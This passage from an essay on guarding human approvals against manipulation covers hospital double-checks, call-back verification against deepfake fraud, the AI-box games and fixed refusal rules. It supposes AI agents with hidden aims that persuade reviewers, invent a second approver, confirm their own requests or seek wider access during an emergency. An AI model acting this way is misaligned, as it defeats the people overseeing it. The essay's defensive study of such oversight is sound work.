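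An AI may also be able to invent the second person. The agent in AISI's incident used a second account to vouch for its malicious code. Counting approvals is useless unless each one comes from a real person with the authority to give it.

### How well double checks work in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. According to Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, American hospitals adopted the practice from engineering in the 1960s. In engineering, a backup component takes over if the main one fails, but nobody tested at the time whether the same approach worked for people.

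*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. The review found insufficient evidence that two checks were better than one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using such checks judiciously. The institute was right that a shortage of good studies doesn't prove the checks fail, but larger studies have since made the case for routine double-checking look weaker.

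One of these, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), covered 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did some kind of check nearly every time, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. Another 92.5% were "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Where the hospital required a double check, doing one was not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors.

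In the same study, when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower than when they didn't. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for help. But the researchers didn't assign nurses to ask for a check, so those who asked may already have been more careful.

Hospital policies often give little guidance on how to double-check medicines. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined policies from 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why independence matters. One medication safety officer told the researchers that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?", which supplies the answer, when they should ask "what is this?"

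Familiarity weakens checks, as it seems to with approval prompts. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". People can also go through every step and still miss a mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors that a double check could have intercepted reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

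### What happens when the checks are independent

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having two people check separately would solve the problem. In a randomised trial, 82 nurses prepared medicines in realistic simulations with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking separately caught 77.7%. If the nurses' misses had been unrelated, the pairs should have caught about 89%. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.49 for these results, although that figure also includes any loss from nurses trying less hard in pairs.

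Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% of errors alone and 67.0% in pairs. Overlapping misses can't explain that drop, because two nurses who missed exactly the same errors would still catch as many together as either would alone. The drop could be due to chance, but the researchers also found signs of social loafing. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

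Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring routine double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Each second check takes 6 to 9 minutes, and looking for a colleague can delay urgent treatment. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay across 4,417 patients. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*, however, maintains that double checks are worth the effort if staff do them properly and selectively, so it too would have nurses do fewer of them.

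Double-checking may work less well against manipulation than against medication errors. A nurse can compare a syringe with a prescription, but someone reviewing an AI's request may have no trustworthy record to compare it with. The AI can also argue for its request. But people might take a rare request to release model weights more seriously than a routine dose of a familiar drug, so we can't tell from the hospital results how well a second approval would work for such a request.

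### The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second check for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people by features such as their faces without their active involvement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This and the other oversight duties in Article 14 apply from December 2027.

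According to the European Commission, the rule would cover, for example, software that takes a picture from a security camera and searches an indexed collection of internet photos for the same person. It wouldn't cover a stadium gate that checks visitors against a blacklist as they step up to a camera, because the visitors take an active part. It also wouldn't cover systems that only confirm someone's claimed identity.

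The requirement doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Wrongful arrests and refusals of asylum are among the worst results of a false match, so this exception could remove the second check where people most need it. Supporters of the exception could answer that police sometimes have to act before a second qualified person is available.

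The word "separately" makes this rule stricter than many of the hospital policies, but it doesn't clearly forbid the second person from knowing what the first decided. Even if the two people work in different rooms, they will both be looking at the match the software chose. Face recognition software picks people who resemble the person in the picture, so both will probably find its mistakes hard to spot. An organisation could reduce this problem by showing each person several similar faces without marking the software's choice.

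### When a second approval is worth its cost

In the example with 10,000 requests, the first reviewer approved about 9,500, including four manipulative ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer who checked every approved request would catch 1.2 of the four on average, or one for about every 7,900 extra reviews. If each review takes £2 of someone's time, each catch costs about £16,000. That is a small amount to spend on preventing the theft of model weights, but far too much for protecting a folder of test files.

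Targeting the riskiest requests makes the rule much cheaper. Suppose an organisation can pick out 500 requests that contain five of the ten manipulative ones. Checking only those a second time would take about 790 reviews per additional catch, or roughly £1,600. The second reviewer would also have fewer tedious routine approvals. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for hospitals, provided managers supply the necessary staff and time. The review found that nurses skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse, problems that software engineers would also recognise.

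The second reviewer should reach a verdict before learning the first one's, and should work from the original evidence. An AI agent requesting approval for a script could give both reviewers the same reassuring description, but the second could read the script without seeing the description. It also helps to choose reviewers who know different things. A database engineer might notice that a command deletes customer records, while a lawyer might notice that the company has promised to keep them.

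The agent must not be able to choose who approves its request. If each of ten colleagues independently misses 10% of manipulative requests, a fixed pair who must both approve will let through 1% of them. But if the agent can ask all ten and needs approval from any two, 26% will get through. One refusal should therefore stop the request, and the next person to see a revised version should be told about the refusal.

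Finally, organisations can measure whether the second approval helps. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of luggage, because people miss more targets when real ones are rare. A company could plant harmless but clearly unacceptable requests among the real ones, and record what each reviewer catches alone and what the pair catches together. If the pair does little better than one person, the company could try separating the reviewers more strictly. It could also drop the second review and give the first person twice as long to examine each request.

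## Does checking through a separate channel work?

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. It provides evidence from outside the original message, which a second approver alone does not, since two people can approve the same fraudulent request if both believe the message. It is a good defence against impersonation, although the support for it comes more from reasoning and individual incidents than from trials. It helps much less when an AI openly makes a request as itself, because nobody doubts who is asking.

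### How the check works

Suppose a finance clerk receives an email that seems to come from a supplier. It gives new bank details and asks for an overdue £40,000 by the end of the day. The clerk should:

1. Stop, without paying, replying or clicking on anything.
2. Find a phone number that the company stored before the email arrived, such as the one in the supplier's contract.
3. Call that number and ask whether the supplier has changed its bank details.
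4. Pay only if the supplier confirms the change. If nobody answers, the payment waits.

Calling a phone number given in the email would defeat the check, because whoever wrote the email also chose the number. A criminal would answer, confirm the new details and leave the clerk more confident. Before voice cloning was a common threat, the FBI (2015) was telling businesses to use "previously known numbers". Nacha (2024), which sets rules for electronic payments between US banks, also advises companies to confirm changed payment instructions through a different channel.

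Calling the stored number works only if the record is correct. A criminal could write in March to say that the supplier has a new phone number, then send new bank details in June. The clerk would follow every step and still reach the criminal. A change of contact details therefore needs the same check, using the old contact details.

Calling the supposed sender is safer than waiting for them to ring, because criminals can make an incoming call appear to come from a trusted person's real number, as a security specialist explains in ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. Faking the caller ID doesn't help the criminal if the clerk dials the stored number. The criminal would then need to have taken over the supplier's phone line or account.

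### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Arup later confirmed that it was the victim, according to the South China Morning Post.

The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, describes how the fraud worked. The employee received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in the UK, who invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The criminals had generated the video in advance from public footage and recordings of the officer's voice, so the employee didn't interact with anyone during the call. After the fake officer gave instructions, the criminals ended the meeting on a pretext and sent more by instant message.

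Fortune (2024) reports that the employee had suspicions at first but put them aside. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts within a week, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. He discovered the fraud only when he contacted the company's headquarters days later, according to China Daily (2024). If he had contacted headquarters before the first transfer, he would probably have prevented the whole loss.

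The criminals used email, video and instant messages, and The Standard reports that they also held one-to-one video calls with staff to seem more credible. Because the criminals had set up all of these channels, agreement between them was no evidence that the request was real, though an employee might reasonably have felt that it was.

### The question that stopped an attempt on Ferrari

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the messages were sent from an unfamiliar number, mentioned a major acquisition and urged him to sign a non-disclosure agreement immediately. He then received a call in what sounded like Vigna's voice. Fortune (2024) reports that the executive noticed slightly mechanical intonation and that the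 caller hung up when he asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier.

This check took place on the same call, so it was not out-of-band verification. It worked because the caller didn't know something the real Vigna would have known. It could have failed if Vigna had recommended the book in an email the criminals had read. A real chief executive might also fail such a check by forgetting the title.

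The executive asked his question because he was already suspicious, but the Arup employee had also been suspicious and carried on. A check that people make only when something feels wrong depends on their ability to detect deception, which they mostly lack. The clerk in the earlier example doesn't need to suspect the supplier's email, because a change of bank details is enough reason to call.

### How well do people recognise cloned voices?

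People often accept a cloned voice as the real person's. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), 304 people listened to pairs of short recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said "same person" about 80% of the time. Another 300 people judged whether single recordings were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

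In a newer experiment, listeners often rejected cloned voices, partly because they often rejected real ones too. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners thought that a clone and a real recording came from the same person in only 59% of responses, but the figure was only 69% when both recordings were real and came from different occasions.

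Recognising a voice is therefore weak evidence that a call is genuine. If one call in ten were cloned, and a listener performed like those in Tang and Groh's experiment, recognising the voice would lower the chance that the call was cloned only from 10% to about 9%.

Most of these listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas an employee may have talked to the same manager for years. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to people who know the original voice well. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, including one that cloned the voice of a professor the participants knew. They correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. That study's result came from a single voice, so it may reflect that particular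 clone more than familiar voices in general.

Brief training may not help either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make them better at telling those voices from real ones.

### What the authorities advise

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) recommends that people independently find a number for the supposed sender and call it. If a contact gets in touch from a new number or platform, the recipient should confirm the new details through a platform they have already verified. The FBI also recommends that families agree on a secret word. Whoever receives the call should ask for the word without saying it, since an impostor who hears it can use it later.

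Some other advice in the same notice is harder to follow. It tells people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but also warns that cloned and real voices "can sound nearly identical". Someone who listens carefully and hears nothing wrong could become too confident that the voice is real.

The Hong Kong police recommend phoning a relative or friend who asks for money in a video or audio recording. They also suggest asking a person on video to turn their head or answer test questions. Those tests should have exposed the Arup video, which was a recording and couldn't respond to requests. They may be less useful now. In July 2026, the FBI warned that scammers were generating video for live chats in which they posed as company executives. Calling the person on a stored number is a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is.

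Someone who searches for an official phone number or website to check a suspicious message could also land on a scammer's page. The FBI describes scammers who copied the website where Americans report internet crime, and it advises people to avoid "sponsored" search results, which often lead to such imitations. A company should therefore store its important contacts in advance, and a person without a stored contact should type in a web address they already know.

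### How much loss does the check prevent?

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to divert a payment. Victims told the FBI they lost about $3 billion this way in 2025. The FBI linked just over $30 million of this, about 1%, to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low.

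If most of these frauds don't need AI, better detection of cloned voices would prevent only a small part of the losses. Calling a number already on file works as well against an ordinary forged email as against a deepfake.

The FBI has been giving this advice for over a decade, but the $3 billion total doesn't show whether it works, because the total doesn't separate companies that called from companies that didn't, and it leaves out payments that a call stopped. How much the check protects a company depends on how often staff call when a fraudulent request arrives and how often the call exposes the fraud. For example, if staff called to check 60% of fraudulent requests and the calls exposed 95% of those, the check would stop 57%. Getting staff to call more often would then help much more than improving the call itself.

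Staff may also skip the confirmation calls that matter most, because people are probably least inclined to check a request that looks genuine and comes from someone senior. Managers could test this by planting fake requests, some more convincing than others, to see which ones staff check.

### Two proposed protocols

Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, argues that companies should protect the decision to pay instead of relying on staff to spot fakes. The paper proposes a protocol called Calm, Check, Confirm:

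- **Calm:** wait at least five minutes before starting to authorise any high-value request, however urgent it seems.
- **Check:** verify the requester's identity through a contact stored in advance, on a channel that played no part in the request.
- **Confirm:** for transactions above a set value, require approval from two people, each of whom verifies the request separately.

The Confirm step is stricter than an ordinary two-person rule because the second person can't rely on the first person's phone call. But if both people look up the number in the same company directory, a criminal who has changed it there could answer both calls.

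Ashraf acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested the underlying model of how these attacks work, and has applied the paper's scheme for classifying incidents only to the Arup fraud. Ashraf also predicts that companies with a compulsory pause will lose less often to such attacks, but doesn't test this. The Arup case gives some reason to doubt that a pause would help. Ashraf thinks criminals succeed by leaving victims too little time to verify a request, but the Arup employee made his transfers over several days. He had plenty of time to call headquarters, so five more minutes would have helped only if he had used them to call.

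*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) applies the computer security principle of "zero trust" to sights and sounds. Under zero trust, a network never trusts a user or device just because it is already inside. Similarly, staff would treat a familiar face on a video call as unverified until they had confirmed the person's identity another way. The proposal combines checks through a separate channel with automatic deepfake detection, staff training and practice drills. Senior managers would also follow the rules themselves and welcome being checked. This may matter a good deal to a junior employee who has to question a request from the chief executive.

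Xavier suggests, among other things, having the employee send a confirmation request to an app on the executive's own phone. A criminal with a cloned voice but no access to the phone couldn't approve the request, and the employee wouldn't have to judge whether the voice was real. But the executive might approve it out of habit, as many developers do with permission prompts. Xavier notes that attackers already exploit this by sending repeated login requests until someone accepts one.

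Xavier's paper doesn't test the framework either. The experiments on cloned voices support the claim that people shouldn't rely on their ears, and the nursing trial in the previous section gives some support for having two people check separately. But these studies don't measure how much fraud either protocol would prevent. The basic check, calling a stored number, has the clearest rationale, because a criminal who controls only the original message can't answer the call.

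### A genuine request can still be a bad one

A call-back can establish that the chief financial officer really did ask for a payment, but not that the payment is wise. Suppose an AI adviser has convinced the officer that the company must buy a struggling supplier this week. The clerk calls the right number, and the officer sincerely confirms the request. The payment then goes through, with everyone having followed the procedure, but without anyone having examined the AI's argument.

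Verifying who sent a request doesn't help when the AI openly makes the request itself. Suppose a company's own agent asks an engineer for permission to delete an old customer database. It says that a full backup exists, nobody has opened the database for six months, and deleting it would save £3,000 a month. The engineer can check these claims against sources that the agent neither chose nor summarised, by restoring a few files from the backup, opening the full access log and looking at the invoice. An extract pasted into the request isn't an independent check, because the agent decided what to include.

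This kind of check is valuable because it catches false claims, which people in the persuasion experiments were bad at noticing. Running the suspicious code also caught false claims in the AISI incident.

But the deletion could be a mistake even if all three of the agent's claims were true. The finance team might use the database every December to prepare the company's tax return. The six-month figure would then be accurate but omit the one fact that mattered. As in Anthropic's farming trial, checking every claim would not reveal what the agent had left out, and might even make people trust its recommendation more.

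The engineer therefore needs an independent source of objections as well as facts. They could ask the finance team what would go wrong if the database disappeared, without first showing them the agent's reasons. The answer might reveal a consideration the agent left out. The engineer would still have to judge whether the saving is worth the risk.

### When the same AI handles the second channel

Ashraf predicts that as more companies adopt call-backs, criminals will increasingly arrange for cloned voices to answer them. An AI already working inside a company might not need to clone a voice. Suppose an assistant drafts the chief financial officer's messages, answers routine questions on her behalf and makes a payment request. A clerk who doubts the request writes to her real address, and the assistant replies that the payment is fine. The same system has then made the request and confirmed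 it, without any outsider breaking in.

This can go wrong even if the assistant has no hidden objective. If it has misread an invoice, it may repeat the mistake in its reply. Asking a second copy of the same model is only a little better, because the copy will tend to favour the same options. A model from another company might have different biases, but it would still be misled if it relied on a summary written by the assistant.

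To keep the channels separate, the company has to stop the AI from changing the evidence people use to check it. For example, the assistant could read the supplier directory, but only a person could edit it. The access logs and backup reports should come straight from the systems that record them. For a large payment, the clerk should speak to the officer directly, on a line the assistant doesn't answer.

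Like a nurse checking medicines, the clerk should ask a question that doesn't supply the answer, such as "Which payments have you approved today?" The officer might reply that she lets the assistant handle payments of that size. The clerk would then know that no person had considered the request, even though it came from the right office.

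## Can rules fixed before the conversation protect the decision?

A rule made in advance can protect a decision even when nobody notices the manipulation. It works best if the person under pressure cannot set it aside. Merely resolving to say no seems to offer weaker protection. In a series of games, people who felt sure they would never release a confined AI went on to release it.

### The AI-box experiments

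In 2002, some people who discussed advanced AI online thought a dangerous system would be harmless if it could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that it would talk the gatekeeper into letting it out. To test this, he played the AI himself in private text chats lasting at least two hours. He offered the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for keeping the AI in. Nathan Russell played in March and David McFadzean in July, and both let it out.

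Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for future games, and said he had kept to the AI's side of them in both of his own:

- The AI's player may lie, threaten and promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking them into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including ignoring logic or dropping out of character.
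- The AI's player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI.
- Neither player may reveal what they said, unless both agree.

A gatekeeper could therefore win by answering "no" for two hours. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* describes the reported AI victories as surprising for this reason.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, for a total of three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

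Others have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, but thinks gatekeepers should normally win. Datawitch, who wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, at first dismissed the challenge because losing seemed impossible, but released an "AI" played by a housemate after about four hours of typing.

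### What the games can and can't show

Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that the secrecy was deliberate, because people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. But secrecy stops anyone from checking why the gatekeeper gave in. A reader of Datawitch's account pointed out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe or wanted to make other people worry about AI. Another reader suggested letting a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions about it. Something like this happened after Tuxedage won as the AI, when someone who had read the log confirmed that both players had followed the rules.

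The known games are also few, and the players volunteered. Gatekeepers who win easily have little reason to write about it, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the published reports. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

A gatekeeper in a game also knows that releasing the "AI" will hurt nobody. Yudkowsky won less often when the stakes were higher, which fits the idea that people resist better when they have something to lose. But he also thought the players in the higher-stakes games were curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them. That could explain the difference too, and three games are too few to tell which explanation is right.

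A human in the AI's role is a poor stand-in for a real AI. In 2002, using a human seemed to make the test easy for the gatekeeper, because the imagined AI was far more capable than any person. AI systems now out-persuade champion debaters, so researchers could run the game with a real one and publish the transcripts, though the low stakes would still be a problem.

If the reports are honest, some people who felt certain they could hold out gave way to another human within hours. That is enough to refute people who thought they were safe because they couldn't imagine an argument that would move them, which was Yudkowsky's stated purpose at the time. It doesn't show that most people would give way, or that every safeguard would fail. His rules excluded several obvious safeguards. Gatekeepers couldn't talk to their friends or make the AI convince a committee. If a gatekeeper asked for a week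 to think, the AI's player could announce that a week had passed and carry on. The games therefore tested one isolated person with only a resolution to rely on.

### Recording one's own judgement first

Under a judgement-first rule, people write down their answer and their reasons before they see the AI's answer. This makes them think of their own arguments without distraction. It also leaves a record, which is useful because people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones than they were.

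The record makes influence measurable too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure called weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 30, hears 50 from the AI and settles on 40 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That can be sensible if the adviser is competent and independent.

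There is some direct evidence that forcing people to think first helps. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this: asking people to decide before they saw an AI's suggestion, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People also liked the designs less, so few staff may use one if their organisation leaves the choice to them.

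People can still be influenced by an AI after giving their own answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked again at their experiment with pathology experts, who had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. The AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the experts' final answers as their own earlier estimate. Most of the farming analysts who stated a preference before the agent disagreed with them also switched.

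The first judgement also needs some evidence behind it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products on five-point scales. Participants first rated each product from the seller's description. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers had edited some of the summaries to reverse their verdict. According to their statistical model, a summary moved people's attitude by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews and about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

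Both groups had recorded a rating before they saw the summary, so recording alone can't explain the difference. People probably resisted the summary better when they had already read something substantial that the AI hadn't written. An operator should therefore read the logs, write down a verdict, and only then read the AI's request. A token entry is probably not enough. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested compulsory written replies, which could be a word or two, and detected no extra protection.

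The AI should not see the person's first answer. If it knows that they started at 30 and will give its advice a weight of 0.5, it can move them to 50 by recommending 70. Seeing the person's answer can also lead an honest AI astray. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians work on diagnoses with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the researchers later examined a sample of 58 cases. When the AI answered second, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first, although the researchers had told it to reason independently. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

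### Requiring the strongest case on both sides

Requiring someone to argue for the other option reveals some of what the AI has left out, even if the person deciding suspects nothing.

The best evidence comes from research on debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked people to judge answers to questions about a story they hadn't read in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Sometimes two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers. At other times, a single reader argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after hearing both sides and 74% after hearing one. These debaters were human. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar task, and human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% with no help.

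These questions had correct answers, and the debaters could quote the story to support their claims. When two methods are defensible, as in the farming trial, there is no single right one for a debate to reveal, but a debate can still show the analyst that there is a choice to make.

An AI with a hidden preference shouldn't write both cases, because it could make one of them weak. A separate AI instructed to win the argument would be better, provided it can examine the original evidence. Another option is to stop the AI from recommending anything. *Show me the evidence* (2026) mentions "evaluative AI" among the designs that encourage people to weigh evidence themselves. Such a system offers evidence for and against the options a person is considering and leaves the conclusion to them. It could still offer evidence selectively.

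A rule that requires equal arguments for both sides works badly when one side is plainly wrong. If an agent asks to delete a company's only backup, the request doesn't deserve a polished defence of equal length, and hearing one might make a tired reviewer more likely to approve it.

### Limiting what the AI can send

Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed, but it still persuaded people about as well as the debaters did.

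Rules can restrict persuasion further by limiting the format of requests. A company could require its agents to request access through a form with fields for the action, the system affected, how long the access should last and how to undo the action. The agent could choose its reason from a list of eight. That choice carries at most three bits of information (2³ = 8), so the agent can't use it to flatter the reviewer, tell a story about a dying patient or argue that the rules are unjust. The agent could still pick a false reason, but the reviewer would have one claim to check instead of thirty.

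A length limit has to cover the whole decision, because an agent restricted to 50 words per message can send 40 messages or divide the argument among several agents. Short messages can also be selective, since even an honest agent may not have room for the caveat that matters. The reviewer should be able to look up further detail in records the agent can't edit, without asking the agent to explain them.

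No experiment has established how short a message must be to prevent a capable AI from manipulating anyone with it. Even six words, such as "Your daughter's school is on fire", could manipulate someone. Fixed forms with a few permitted answers are therefore safer than short free text, though they suit routine requests much better than unusual ones.

### Waiting, or giving the decision to someone else

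A compulsory delay removes the pressure to answer at once. Tuxedage advises people playing the AI to plan their arguments beforehand, control the pace and leave the gatekeeper no time to think, which suggests that this pressure matters. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released the AI played by Tuxedage, decided "after a fair bit of thought" that the release had been a mistake. This is one anecdote about a game, but it is what one would expect if some persuasion depends on rushing people.

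Persuasion probably won't wear off enough during a one-day pause to protect people. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 60% of the effect of favourable conversations about social media remained after three weeks. A delay is more useful if the person uses it, for example to test the AI's claims or ask a colleague for objections. The person also needs to stop talking to the AI during the pause, because otherwise it has more time to persuade them.

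The default at the end of the delay also matters. EU law lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but the sale stands if the buyer does nothing. For an AI's request, it is safer if the approval lapses unless the person confirms it the next day. The request then isn't approved if the person loses interest or forgets why it seemed so important.

If someone outside the conversation makes the decision, it doesn't depend on anyone resisting the AI's persuasion in the moment. One person talks to the AI and gathers information, but only a second person, who sees the original evidence and never talks to the AI, can approve the action. This fails if the AI convinces the first person, who then repeats its case to the second. The first person should therefore pass on a description of the proposed action and the relevant records, without a recommendation.

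### Absolute refusal rules

The simplest rule is to refuse a certain kind of request every time, however good the AI's argument is. People don't have to detect manipulation to follow it. Ignoring the argument can be reasonable, because a strong argument is evidence for a request only if bad requests tend to come with weaker arguments. A sufficiently persuasive AI could make an equally strong case for a good request or a bad one.

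Such a rule also rejects every honest request. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 10 of them manipulative, a single reviewer approves four of the manipulative ones and refuses about 500 honest ones. A total ban stops those four but refuses about 9,500 more honest requests, so it is worthwhile only if approving a manipulative request does about 2,400 times as much harm as refusing an honest one. If 100 of the 10,000 were manipulative, the figure would drop to about 235. A ban on releasing model weights could easily be worthwhile by this measure, but a ban on reading log files would not be.

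People can also talk themselves out of a rule, or be talked out of it. Without attacking the rule itself, an AI can argue that this case falls outside the definition, that whoever wrote the rule would have wanted an exception, or that following it exactly will cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Such arguments will occasionally be right, which makes them hard to dismiss. The gatekeepers in the AI-box games had to refuse only one request, to let the AI out, and some of them still agreed to it.

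The remedy is to take away the power to break the rule. Some banks and shops use safes with time-delay locks, which staff can't open any sooner however hard a robber presses them. Similarly, if an operator's account can't grant administrator rights, an AI can persuade the operator to grant them without any harm resulting.

### The case for discretion

Zeller (2026), in *How to Outsmart an AI*, points out that there is usually nothing wrong with changing one's mind in response to a good argument, and that conversations with AI have helped people reconsider conspiracy theories. A doctor who never accepted an AI's second opinion would be protected from manipulation, but patients would be worse off whenever the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. Rules also can't anticipate every case. The child-welfare workers who overrode faulty risk scores made better decisions than they would have under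 a rule to follow the software.

The usual reply is that people can give up their discretion for a few decisions and keep it for nearly everything else. The best candidates for fixed rules are decisions where one mistake could be disastrous and irreversible, and where honest requests are rare or can wait. Examples are releasing model weights, letting an agent switch off its own monitoring, and giving it control of backups. Choosing a pension fund doesn't meet these conditions, although a saver might still adopt a rule never to move money on the day an AI suggests it.

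Someone still has to use discretion in deciding what goes on the list and when to change it. If they consult an AI about that, it will influence them earlier instead. But they can decide slowly, with several people, before any particular request comes up.

### An emergency request for wider access

Suppose an AI agent looks after a hospital's 2,000 computers and can read their logs and restart them. At 2 a.m. it tells the only operator on duty that ransomware is locking about 40 computers an hour, and asks for administrator rights over the whole network to isolate the infected ones.

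If the operator has discretion, they may check the logs and find that the attack is real. The check is worth making, but it can't show what the agent will do with the rights. An agent with a hidden objective could wait for a real emergency and send the same message an honest agent would. The operator also has to decide while more computers are locking up. Pathology experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues gave the AI's advice more weight when they were short of time, and an operator might do the same. Approval could stop the attack within minutes if the agent is honest and competent, but it would give a dishonest or incompetent agent control of every computer, including the ones that hold the logs and backups.

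Now suppose the hospital decided months ago that nobody may widen an agent's access during an incident, and the operator's account cannot do so. The operator can disconnect any department from the network with a prepared command. An on-call engineer holds the administrator password and takes 25 minutes to respond. Even if the operator disconnects nothing in the meantime, about 17 more computers lock up.

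The hospital lost 17 computers because of the rule if the agent was honest, but the rule may have saved all 2,000 if it wasn't. For an operator who would otherwise have approved every request, the rule is worthwhile if the chance of a harmful request is more than about 0.8% (17 divided by 2,017). If the operator would have caught 60% of harmful requests without refusing any honest ones, the threshold rises to about 2%. These calculations include only computers, though a hospital would care much more about patients.

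The agent might argue that restoring rights it had last month doesn't count as wider access. A tired operator might accept that if the rule were just a line in a manual. Here, all the operator can do is ring the engineer, who should look at the logs before hearing the agent's case.

The rule could still go badly wrong if the engineer does not answer, or if the infection reaches intensive care, where disconnecting the monitors could be more dangerous than the ransomware. The hospital can prepare for both by having a second engineer on call and a separate procedure for intensive care. It can also keep a sealed emergency account for a person, rather than the agent, to use. The account would alert senior staff when someone opens it and expire after an hour.
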